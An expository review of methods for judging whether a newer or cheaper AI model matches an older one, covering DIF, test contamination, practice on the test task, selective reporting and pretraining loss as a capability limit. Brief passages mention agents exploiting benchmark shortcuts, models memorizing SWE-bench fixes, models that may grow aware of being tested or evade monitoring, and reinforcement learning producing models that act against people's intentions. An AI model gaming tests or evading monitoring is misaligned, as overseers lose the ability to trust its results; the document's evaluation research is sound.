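A newer model's odds of answering correctly are therefore 2.4 times those of an older model with a similar overall score. Exam researchers often convert this ratio to an index of differential item functioning (DIF) by multiplying its natural logarithm by 2.35, as *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (2025) describes. The index here is 2.1, and zero would mean no DIF.

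One such question hardly affects a benchmark score. But if a tenth of the questions each favored newer models by 20 percentage points at equal ability, newer models would score 2 points too high overall, which is 40% of a 5-point margin.

The method cannot detect a change that affects every question equally. If all the questions became easier for newer models by the same amount, those models' overall scores would rise too, so the method would compare them with better older models and find no difference. To detect such a change, testers have to sort the models by their results on questions they have other reasons to think are unaffected.

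### Why AI models make poor samples

Even with 120 models, the odds ratio of 2.4 in the example is just short of significance at the 5% level. Real comparisons often have fewer models, and many of those are related. *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (Sühr, Dorner et al., 2026) notes that the Hugging Face leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, many of which come from very few pretrained ones. If 60 models came from six base models, and those with the same base gave nearly the same answers, the 60 would provide little more information than six. Models can also resemble each other because they share training data or because one was trained on another's output (distillation).

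A "generation" of models is also a loose group. OpenAI released GPT-4o mini only two months before its first reasoning model, so sorting by date could put two models with very different training in the same group. A loading describes how much scores rise with ability across many models, so testers cannot estimate one for GPT-4 alone. They can only check whether the test works the same way for groups that resemble the two models.

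*Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review, describes the systematic study of differential item functioning (DIF) between model families as only just beginning. In one of the few examples, *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), Stewart, Botter and colleagues examined 398 prompts from HarmBench, a test of whether models refuse harmful requests. They compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models in three ability bands. When they matched the models on a single overall score, 13 prompts showed DIF. Only one still did after they separately scored direct requests, requests set in a longer context and requests for copyrighted text.

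The single score had probably mixed several abilities. Whether a model reproduces a copyrighted text depends mostly on what it has memorized, which has little to do with its tendency to refuse dangerous requests. But Stewart and colleagues point out that the separate scores come from the same prompts as the DIF test, so using them may have hidden real differences between the developers.

### What testers can still do

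The most direct check is to look at the questions on which the two models disagree. Suppose a test has 100 questions on factual recall and 100 on reasoning, and both models score 60% overall. Only the reference is right on 24 recall questions and 6 reasoning questions, while only the candidate is right on 6 recall and 24 reasoning questions. The candidate is then 18 points behind on recall and 18 points ahead on reasoning. Chance alone would rarely produce a split this uneven. This comparison needs only two models, but it requires the reference's answer to every question.

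Testers can also change the set of questions and check whether the match still holds. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, did this for five benchmarks and five model families, including Llama and Qwen. They kept the half of the questions with the least DIF between families, preserving the mix of topics and difficulty, and then rescored the models. They used different developers' models for choosing the questions and for scoring, so that the choice wouldn't favor the models being scored.

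The overall rankings barely changed. But on four of the benchmarks, 31% to 47% of the model pairs from different families that had been within one point of each other switched order. With random halves of the same size, typically only 11% to 25% did. On the fifth benchmark, WinoGrande, about a third switched in both cases. Two nearly tied models can switch order and still be within 5 points of each other, so this is mainly evidence against claims that two models match to within about a point.

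A third option is to refit the scale without one group of models. Zheng and Yang left out each family in turn, and the result held for the same four benchmarks. *RIDE* (2025) added five models to the 35 it had used to estimate the difficulty of 2,000 mathematics questions, and the order of difficulty hardly changed. This is a weak check, because five more models cannot easily change an order estimated from 35. To check a match between generations, testers should fit the scale once with only older models and once with only newer ones, and compare the difficulties. Federiakin notes that BIG-Bench is partly comparable across both versions of the Hugging Face leaderboard, so testers could start with its tasks.

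### The case against assuming invariance

Sühr and colleagues argue mainly against giving AI models tests designed for people, which they compare to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm and getting a number even though the robot has no pulse. They extend the argument to comparisons between AI models. MMLU has 1,763 law questions and 303 chemistry questions, so a developer can raise a model's average by training it on law. They say it would be absurd to conclude that the model had become more generally intelligent. Because developers train their models on different data, MMLU may not measure the same thing in all of them.

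This argument shifts the burden of proof, but it does not show that invariance fails for any particular pair of models. It also matters less for narrower claims. If two models do equally well on a large set of law questions, the number of chemistry questions in MMLU doesn't affect whether they match on law. Sühr and colleagues themselves accept that benchmarks are useful for ranking models.

### The evidence for one broad ability

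The main evidence on the other side is that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Researchers measure this with factor analysis or principal component analysis, which look for a few dimensions that account for most of the differences in scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variance among 156 models on ten benchmarks. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports almost 70%, and *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) found 79% for 96 model configurations on 12 benchmarks. The single-score model of Ho and colleagues also predicts results fairly well, with an average R² of 0.81 on benchmarks with more than 40 scores.

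These figures exaggerate how much a match on one score reveals. Epoch AI points out that newer models are better at almost everything, so any two benchmarks will correlate if the data cover several years. In Krakauer (2026), *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, the first component explained 90% of the variance among 19 models, but 77% after an adjustment for release date. After a similar adjustment by Zhu, the first factor's share of the variance common to the benchmarks fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the interval for that drop included zero. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor is largely a proxy for model size. If so, it is least reliable for comparing a large model with a small successor, where scores no longer rise with size.

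Even when a general factor is strong, models with equal general ability can have very different scores on a benchmark. If the factor explains 75% of the variance in scores, the standard deviation among models that are equal on that factor is half the overall one, because √0.25 = 0.5. If the overall standard deviation is 20 points, it would be 10 points for models of equal general ability.

There is little evidence on whether the structure of abilities has stayed the same between generations. Krakauer looked at four benchmarks, including MMLU and HumanEval, and found that the first component explained 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024. It explained only 64% among four models released since September 2024, when reasoning models arrived, but four models are far too few to establish a change. The loadings on these benchmarks stayed almost constant as Krakauer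 added newer models, but the analysis still included the older ones, which biases the result toward stability. When the analysis also included GPQA Diamond, the loadings shifted noticeably, mostly because of one model, DeepSeek V3.

### A direct test across languages

In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) tested invariance directly by giving the same models the same questions in several languages. They ran 102 models on MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems, in 11 languages, and 103 models on a translated version of MMLU in seven. All the models had fewer than 20 billion weights. They then estimated each question's properties separately for each language.

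Agreement between languages equals 1 when every language ranks the questions in the same order. For difficulty, agreement was 0.54 on MGSM and 0.51 to 0.66 in the six subject areas of MMLU. For discrimination, it was only 0.19 on MGSM and 0.13 to 0.32 on MMLU. Noise in the estimates does not explain the disagreement between languages, because estimates from separate halves of the models agreed well within each language.

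Dhar and colleagues looked for DIF using the quarter of questions with the most stable difficulty as anchors. After correcting for each language's overall difficulty, they found DIF relative to English in 48.3% of the other MGSM questions and 31.8% of the MMLU questions. The MMLU figure for Swahili was 69%. The chance of a correct answer on the affected questions shifted by roughly 38 percentage points in both benchmarks.

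Model rankings were much more stable. Dhar and colleagues chose half of the questions using difficulty estimates from one language, then compared the models' ranking on that half with their ranking on the full test in another language. The correlation was typically 0.95 for MGSM and 0.88 for MMLU.

The study compares versions of a test rather than generations of models, so it does not show how much DIF to expect between GPT-4 and a later model. It does show that stable rankings are poor evidence of invariance, because many questions can change while the rankings stay nearly the same. It also means that models found to match in English need a separate test before anyone concludes that they match in Swahili.

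### Models with different strengths

Models from different developers have recognizably different profiles of strengths and weaknesses. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Burnham (2025) found that a general component explained about half the variance in Epoch AI's data. A second component, which was only borderline significant, weighted tests of computer use and office tasks positively and tests of vision and advanced mathematics negatively. The five models that scored highest on this second component were all Anthropic's Claude models, and the five that scored lowest were all OpenAI's.

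Burnham offers two explanations for the general component. One underlying ability may improve performance on everything, or developers may be working separately on many abilities at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either case. Two models with the same general score would match nearly everywhere if the first explanation is right, but if the second is right, how widely they match would depend on where each developer had put its effort. Burnham takes the Claude pattern as weak evidence for the second.

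The prediction errors in Ho and colleagues' study show a similar pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, the set of software bugs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its general score predicted, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which tests the use of images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

A model's relative strengths can also change from one version to the next. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) compares general ECI scores with separate scores for software engineering and mathematics. Most Claude models scored above their general ECI in software engineering and below it in mathematics, but for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 the gap in mathematics had shrunk to less than a point. Epoch AI also warns that a highly specialized model may have a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field,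 so a single score can hide a match in that field.

The four-ability version of the ECI is meant to measure such profiles directly. It separates abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic tasks, and older question-answering tests, and it predicts scores left out of the fit much better than a single-ability version does. However, the data are so sparse that the fit needs a built-in expectation that each new release in a model family improves on the last. Anyone testing whether a later model has caught up with an earlier one in the same family should be cautious about using this version, because the answer is partly built into it.

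### Reasoning and factual recall

Cheap successors are usually weakest at recalling facts, as GPT-4o mini is on SimpleQA. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) helps explain this by separating facts a model has not stored from facts it has stored but fails to recall. As models grew from 1 billion to 27 billion weights, the share of facts they had not stored fell from 85% to 23%. Frontier models had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but failed to recall 26% to 34% of them when answering directly and 11% to 12% when allowed to think first.

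Thinking can make up for part of a small model's disadvantage in recalling facts. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) found that thinking improved recall on SimpleQA and another set of factual questions, and that weaker models gained more. It counted a question as answered if any of up to 100 attempts was correct, so a user who asks once may see a smaller benefit.

More computation does not appear to increase how much a model can store. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) studied models that pass text through the same layers several times before answering. The models stored about two bits of factual knowledge per weight whether they used one pass or four, so a small candidate model may lack facts that extra computation cannot supply.

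The choice of factual questions also affects the result. *Predictable Confabulations* reports that larger models mainly gain recall of rarer topics. A small candidate could therefore match a large reference on questions about famous people and events but not on questions about obscure ones. Testers should report results for common and rare topics separately. They should also say whether the candidate could search the web, since it could then look up facts that it has not stored.

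### When one score is enough

One score is enough to support a claim that is only about overall level. It is often enough for a cost trend too, but weak factual recall recurs in small successors, so its effect does not average out across pairs. A trend based on such pairs will overstate how fast the cost of recall-dependent work is falling.

Testers need to show a match on each ability separately when someone plans to replace the reference in a particular job, or when a rule concerns a particular danger. They should do the same if the models differ greatly in size, if they come from different developers, or if only one is a reasoning model. The plan should list the abilities that the job or rule depends on and set a margin for each. The candidate has to pass on all of them, so a better score in programming cannot make up for failing on recall. If the reference has been retired and no record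 of its answers covers one of these abilities, the claim has to leave that ability out.

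## Correcting for questions the later model has already seen

Contamination, or training on the test questions, usually helps the candidate more than the reference, because a benchmark published between their training dates can appear only in the candidate's data. Even if a benchmark is older than both models, copies and discussions of it have had longer to spread across the web by the time the candidate trains.

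However, a model older than a benchmark may still have trained on its answers. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified, for example, come from bugs that programmers had already fixed in public.

A score can be too high for several reasons:

- Exact copies: the training data contain the test questions or answers word for word.
- Paraphrases: the training data contain reworded questions, or other data sets that someone built from the benchmark.
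- Training on the test task: the model has practiced on other questions of the same type, without seeing the test itself.
- Selective reporting: the developer publishes the scores that make its model look good and leaves out the rest.

### How 4 points can turn a failure into a pass

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and the margin is 5 points. The reference scores 42%, and the candidate would score 36% if it had never seen any of the questions. That 6-point gap exceeds the margin, so the candidate should fail a non-inferiority test. But it has memorized the answers to about 63 questions. It would have answered 36% of those correctly anyway, so memorizing them adds about 4 points and it scores 40%.

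Because both models answer the same questions, the standard error of the gap is about √(0.24 / 1,000), or 1.55 points. t₁ must be at least 1.645 to pass.

| | No inflation | 4 points of inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Gap | −6 points | −2 points |
| t₁ | (−6 + 5) / 1.55 = −0.65 | (−2 + 5) / 1.55 = 1.94 |
| Lower end of the 90% interval | −8.5 points | −4.5 points |
| Result | Fail | Pass |
| Chance of passing if testers repeat the comparison with 1,000 similar questions | 1% | 61% |
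| The same with 4,000 questions | 0.2% | 99% |

A larger test only makes the false match more likely.

Testers who can't measure the inflation can at least report how much of it would overturn a pass. Here the lower end of the interval is half a point inside the margin, so half a point of inflation would be enough. If the candidate had scored 1 point above the reference, it would have taken about 3.5 points of inflation.

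### Exact copies and paraphrases

An early test for memorized questions used GSM1k, a new set of problems written to resemble GSM8K. According to *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), some models' accuracy was up to 8% lower on the new problems. Several model families did worse on them at almost every size and version. The drop tended to be larger for models that were more likely to generate GSM8K's questions, which suggests memorization was part of the cause. Frontier models showed little or no drop.

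That pattern complicates comparing an expensive reference model with a cheap candidate, because the candidate's score may be inflated while the reference's is sound. But even the worst-affected model families could solve many problems they had not seen, so their scores were inflated but still meaningful.

By 2026, there was also evidence that frontier models had memorized parts of a different test. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-5 prompted GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reveal what they had memorized about each task. GPT-5 had access to the official fix and could try different prompts over 15 turns. For the strongest cases, a second model checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away. All three models reproduced the official fix or exact details of the task description for some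 tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only its ID.

This experiment shows that the models had seen some of the tasks, but not how much this raised their scores. One clue to the size of the gain is that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. Many tasks have faulty tests that require something the description doesn't mention, such as a parameter with a particular name. In one of them, GPT-5.2's written reasoning showed that it knew from the software's release notes which parameter the developers had added. The 31 tasks are 6.2% of the benchmark, so the gain from them alone could exceed a 5-point margin, although the model may have solved some by luck or good guesswork.

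OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro, where the same experiment found fewer and milder cases of contamination and no model could reproduce a complete fix. The best score on SWE-bench Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after an audit suggested that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

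Developers often remove test questions from their training data by searching for matching text, but this misses reworded questions. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a study of AI agents that exploit shortcuts, notes that test material can also enter through data sets derived from a benchmark, without any exact match.

A developer with access to the training data can search more thoroughly. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared the full text of 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, including GSM8K, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. This is practical for a small set of tasks, but it does not cover the model's pretraining data. Outsiders usually cannot run such a search because few developers publish their training data.

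### Practice on the same type of question

A model can gain an advantage without having seen any test questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, studied this in 56 open base models, which have only been pretrained, with 70 million to 70 billion weights. The researchers split the models at November 2023, around when developers began to describe adding question-and-answer data to pretraining or choosing data by its effect on benchmark scores.

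They then estimated the newer models' lead at equal training compute with the formula

accuracy = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

Here C is the training compute, c is the compute at which models start to do better than guessing, and r is the score from guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead, which was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K.

Next, they trained every model on the same practice questions for each test. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and the newer models' lead shrank by more than 90%, to about half a point on both tests.

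Two further experiments support the explanation that the newer models had practiced more. In one, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave the practice only to copies of the older models. The copies gained 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models' original lead. Giving both groups further practice removed the difference.

The other experiment changed the format of the questions. In the usual version of ARC Challenge, a science test, the software checks which answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Newer models had no lead over older ones on this version. When the researchers listed the four options and asked the model to pick a letter, as MMLU does, newer models led by 12 points. The reverse change to MMLU cut their lead from 6.8 points to 0.8. Memorized answers would not explain why the lead depends on the format, so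 the newer models were probably better at multiple-choice questions rather than more knowledgeable.

The correction worked less well on some harder tests.

| Test | Newer models' lead | Size of the gap after equal practice |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 1.4 points | 0.2 points |
| MuSR (multistep reasoning) | 1.5 points | 0.0 points |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 2.5 points | 1.5 points |
| MMLU Pro | 3.6 points | 2.4 points |
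| MATH Level 5 | 1.6 points | 1.3 points |

The remaining gaps on MMLU Pro and MATH Level 5 are statistically significant, possibly because the practice questions did not suit these tests. MMLU Pro offers ten options, while most of the practice questions had four. When the researchers cut MMLU Pro to four options, the gap after practice was 1.6 points and no longer significant. But the newer models may also have been better at difficult material.

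A related analysis estimated the lead remaining on the two original tests at −0.4 points on MMLU, with a standard error of 0.9, and 0.0 points on GSM8K, with a standard error of 3.2. The 90% intervals are therefore about −1.9 to 1.1 points for MMLU and −5.3 to 5.3 points for GSM8K. The MMLU result is good evidence that almost no lead remained. The GSM8K result is still consistent with a real lead of 5 points in mathematics, though that is far below the original 19.

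### Whether equal practice removes real progress

Choosing between four listed answers has little use outside tests, so it seems fair to remove the newer models' advantage in it. The case for doing the same with GSM8K is weaker, because practicing on 600,000 mathematics problems presumably teaches a model some mathematics as well as the format of the test. A customer who needs help with school mathematics has no reason to discount a good score because the developer trained the model in that subject.

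Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues do not regard such training as cheating. They compare it to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organizers did not ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up.

The result also concerns models with equal training compute, which may cost very different amounts to run. The researchers found that Llama 3 8B closely matched Llama 2 70B, which took a similar amount of compute to train but has nearly nine times as many weights. The newer model is much cheaper to run, and correcting for practice does not change that.

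*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) distinguishes a model's performance as released from its potential after further training. The study gave 61 models the same further training for each of 24 benchmarks. Two benchmarks ranked a pair of models in the same order about 76% of the time before this training and about 88% afterward. A match between models is therefore more likely to hold on other tests if both have first had the same training. None of the models had more than 14 billion weights, so the result may not apply to the largest models.

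A model's score can depend heavily on its practice material. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) trained one small model on 1,000 examples from each of several data sets, and its accuracy on 500 mathematics problems varied by over 16% depending on the data set. They propose a method that needs only one example with a known answer. After learning from that example, the model practices on the test questions without seeing the answers, and the software rewards it for giving the answer it produces most often.

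Wang and Heckel applied this method to a mathematics model with 7 billion weights and to several versions that other researchers had trained further for reasoning. In published results, those versions led the original model by an average of 27 points, but that lead almost vanished after the practice. One exception, a version trained on the output of the stronger model DeepSeek-R1, kept its lead.

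They conclude that many reported gains in reasoning came from familiarity with the task. But the practice they gave the original model is itself reinforcement learning, so that model may have learned to reason better during it. If so, the other versions did reason better than the original until it caught up.

The right comparison depends on how people will use the models. For a claim about the price of a service, testers should compare the models as sold, because customers benefit from any training the developer has already done. For a company that plans to train an open model on its own data, performance after equal practice is more relevant.

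### Which scores developers report

Developers may work hardest on the benchmarks they report, or report the ones on which they do best. Ho and colleagues tested for this by splitting recent benchmarks into two groups. The first had nine benchmarks for which at least one of eight AI developers had published a score, and the second had ten for which none had. They used only benchmarks from 2024 or later, to keep the groups similar in difficulty, and estimated each model's capability separately from each group.

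Capabilities were 0.12 units higher on average when estimated from the benchmarks that developers report. This difference equals two to three months of progress, or about the effect of doubling the training compute. To see whether chance could explain it, Ho and colleagues split the benchmarks at random 100 times and compared the two halves. They repeated this test with different anchor benchmarks. The p-values ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 and averaged 0.22, which means that random splits produced a difference this large roughly one time in five.

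This result is too weak to show whether developers inflate their scores. With only 19 benchmarks, the test could easily miss a moderate bias. If 0.22 were an ordinary two-sided p-value, the standard error would be about 0.10 units and the 90% interval would run from −0.04 to 0.28. The data are therefore compatible with both no bias and a bias equal to half a year of progress. Ruling out a bias large enough to matter would require an equivalence test.

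The estimated bias of 0.12 units is also twice the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini, which is 0.06 units. Subtracting 0.12 from GPT-4o mini's score would be wrong, because the estimate is an average over many models and GPT-4's score may be inflated too. Only the difference in inflation between the two models affects the comparison, and this test did not measure it.

The test can also miss biases that affect both groups of benchmarks. For example, if developers train their models on multiple-choice questions, scores may rise on every multiple-choice benchmark, whether or not anyone reports the results.

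### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Main costs | What it cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|
| New questions written to the old specification | Writing and checking the questions, and running both models on them | Practice on the same type of question |
| Private test | Paying experts to write the questions, and making it harder for outsiders to find errors | Leaks, and practice on the same type of question |
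| Questions dated after both models' training | Finding enough new material, and running both models on it | New questions that closely resemble old ones, and practice on the same type |
| Equal practice | Training both models, which requires access to their weights | Memorized answers, and the removal of real progress |

The test needs many new questions. In the earlier example, 1,000 new questions would measure the true gap of −6 points with a standard error of 1.55. With only 200, about as many as in GPQA Diamond, the candidate would have to outscore the reference to pass. Testers cannot keep the precision of the old test by using the new questions only to estimate the inflation and then subtracting it from the old gap. The estimated inflation is the gap on the old questions minus the gap on the new ones, so the subtraction leaves only the new gap.

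The new questions don't need to be exactly as hard as the old ones if both models answer them, because any difference in difficulty affects both. Difficulty matters more when the reference is no longer available and only the candidate can be tested on the new questions. A drop in the candidate's score could then mean either that it had memorized old answers or that the new questions are harder. Giving both sets of questions to other models trained before the old benchmark appeared can help distinguish these explanations.

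Private tests avoid this problem if the reference model was tested while it was still on sale and the questions have stayed private since. But they are expensive. For its GDPval benchmark, OpenAI has experts write the tasks in private and trained reviewers grade the answers, which it calls "resource-intensive". Keeping questions private also does little to stop newer models from gaining an advantage through practice on the same type of question. Access to GPQA's questions was restricted, but newer models still had a lead on it, which disappeared once older and newer models had equal practice. Even without a leak, developers who can submit models to a private test repeatedly may learn from the results which kinds of answers score well.

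Questions written after all of both models' training, including later updates, protect best against exact copies, because the models cannot have trained on text that did not exist. Testers also have to block web access. A new question may still be a lightly altered version of an old one.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used about 10,000 hours on H100 chips to give 56 models equal practice, an average of about 180 hours per model. Many laboratories can afford that much computing time, but outsiders cannot do this with GPT-4 because its weights are private. Equal practice also doesn't remove memorized answers, so testers should combine it with new questions where they can.

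For a closed model, changing the question format is a partial check that takes less work. Testers can ask multiple-choice questions without listing the options and see whether the two models still match. If the candidate falls behind, practice with the format probably raised its original score.

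## Using prediction loss in place of tests

Developers can also compare two models by giving both the same unseen text and measuring how badly each one predicts the next token. This measure, called pretraining loss, avoids several of the problems described so far, because nobody has to write questions, grade answers, or tune prompts and harnesses. Testers can use text written after both models finished training, which takes far less work to collect than new exam questions.

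Current models are also not known to be near the lowest possible loss. A loss of zero would require predicting every token with certainty. Real text is never fully predictable, so the minimum is above zero, but nobody knows its exact value, and the leading models are still improving. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that loss still tracks progress while many benchmarks no longer do.

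A developer can measure the loss of any old model whose weights it has kept, including checkpoints, the copies saved partway through training. Outsiders can do this only for models with public weights, so for GPT-4 they depend on what OpenAI publishes.

### Loss, perplexity and bits per byte

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". After doing this for every token in a text, the tester calculates

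loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

Here N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model gave the token that came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so researchers also call the loss "log-perplexity". A loss of 0.90 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 41%. The perplexity is then 2.46, so the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among two and a half equally likely tokens.

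Both measures depend on the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. Short tokens are easier to predict than long ones. For example, a model can assign a probability close to 1 to "late" after "choco". A tokenizer that makes shorter tokens therefore lowers the loss per token without making the model better at predicting the text.

Bits per byte corrects for this by dividing the total loss by the length of the text, which is the same for every model:

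bits per byte = (loss × number of tokens) / (number of bytes × ln 2)

In this invented example, two models predict the same 1,000 bytes of text equally well.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tokens | 250 | 325 |
| Total loss | 225 | 225 |
| Loss per token | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| Perplexity | 2.46 | 2.00 |
| Bits per byte | 0.325 | 0.325 |

Bits per byte also measures compression, which is why researchers describe language models as compressors. A byte is eight bits, so a compression program using either model could store this text in about 4% of its original size.

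Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which makes their loss per token look lower. OpenAI staff replied that this is easy to adjust for. They are right about the difference in tokens, but testers also have to give both models the same amount of preceding text, because a model predicts better when it has more of the document as context.

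### OpenAI's figures and its proposed limits

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the company's internal loss figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) and argued that developers should use perplexity to compare their models. Pachocki acknowledged that the figures would help competitors judge where OpenAI stands.

OpenAI measured the prediction loss of the base models behind 13 of its releases, starting with GPT-3.5, on a fixed set of code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. By these lines, it fell more in the nine months after February than in the three years before.

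The slow period makes it hard to identify matches by loss. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses, although they were released almost three years apart. Yet GPT-5, which came out before GPT-5.2, scores 24 points higher than GPT-4 on the ECI.

Measurement problems may contribute to this. Mowshowitz notes a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for its change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer split the code into 5% fewer tokens, a model with a loss of 0.90 would appear to have a loss of 0.95. If loss falls by 0.022 a year, that difference would hide about two years of progress. OpenAI also says it had only a small amount of held-out data. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement, which Mowshowitz doubts but does not rule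 out.

The best argument for using loss is that a benchmark can detect only the abilities someone thought to test. Pachocki believes that surprising new abilities come mainly from better compression. If so, falling loss can be a sign of new abilities before anyone knows what they are. But it doesn't indicate which abilities to expect. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

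Davidmanheim quotes Pachocki as expecting further "transformative capabilities" when loss falls to about 0.68 to 0.70. At that level, a model typically gives the right token a probability of about 50%. Pachocki does not know what the new abilities will be, but expects such models to be harder to audit and more aware of being tested. Developers should therefore agree on how to evaluate these models before anyone uses them.

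He also proposes "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's methods of monitoring models' written reasoning. He expects new abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70, but he does not say that the first limit should be there.

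### Anthropic's counterexamples

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with the company's loss curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He mainly objects that it leaves out the reinforcement learning that follows. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the figures Kaplan used, which combine OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI.

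| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, but their scores differ by up to 22 points. One would expect this if OpenAI built all three on similar base models and then gave o1 and o3 much more reinforcement learning. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its October 2024 update (often called 3.6) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet have nearly equal losses but score 130, 133 and 140.

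GPT-4.5 is a stronger counterexample, because it has a better loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Its lead in loss equals more than a year of progress at the pace before 2026. A limit based only on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 is more capable.

Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower limit but no upper limit on what a model can do. The reference model's later training therefore matters when loss is used to claim that two models match. A candidate with the same loss as GPT-4 has probably had more effective later training, so it is likely to be at least as good. This supports a claim of non-inferiority but not equivalence, because the candidate could be far better. If the reference is o3, even a lower loss is weak evidence of a match, as GPT-4.5 demonstrates.

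Kaplan's other objections concern what developers would do under a limit. Developers could easily make their loss look worse without making the model weaker, according to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on his article from 凤凰网. Ivanov gives an extreme example in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. A model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity on any text that contains one, however capable it is otherwise. Davidmanheim accepts that deliberate sabotage is easy but thinks loss is otherwise harder to manipulate than most alternatives.

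A developer that wanted to claim a match could lower its model's loss by training it on text that resembles the test text, much as it could train it for a benchmark. Keeping the test text secret would make this harder, but outsiders would then have to trust whoever held it.

Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining would push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments, and ifeng (凤凰网) reports that the company has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents.

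The two sides disagree less than the exchange might suggest. Pachocki's proposal already includes other measurements, and Kaplan wants to track loss alongside the finished model's general ability, its ability to evade monitoring and its effect on the speed of AI research. Pachocki has the better argument for watching loss as an early warning. But Kaplan's figures are hard to rebut when deciding whether two finished models match, because loss leaves out abilities that users pay for.

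### How much models improve at the same loss

Ivanov estimated how much ability is not reflected in prediction loss, using 19 reasoning models with public weights. The models were released between January 2025 and July 2026 and have between 8 billion and 1 trillion weights. Ivanov included every reasoning model that had both an ECI score and an available base model, except DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was too large to run on the computer used.

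For each model, Ivanov measured the base model's loss, adjusted so that the tokenizer would not affect it. The test text came from nine data sets of web pages, code and other material, all newer than the models' training data. Ivanov then fitted the formula

ECI score = a + b × loss + c × release date

The coefficient c is the yearly rise in scores among models with the same loss. It was 6.9 points, with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight reasoning models had been gaining 13.3 points a year in total, so scores at a fixed loss rose about half as fast (52%, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%).

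At this rate, two models with equal loss would differ by the full 3-point margin if they were released about five months apart. The time between releases would be about seven and a half months at the interval's lower end and about four at its upper end. Equal loss is therefore weak evidence that finished models from different years match, at least among models like these.

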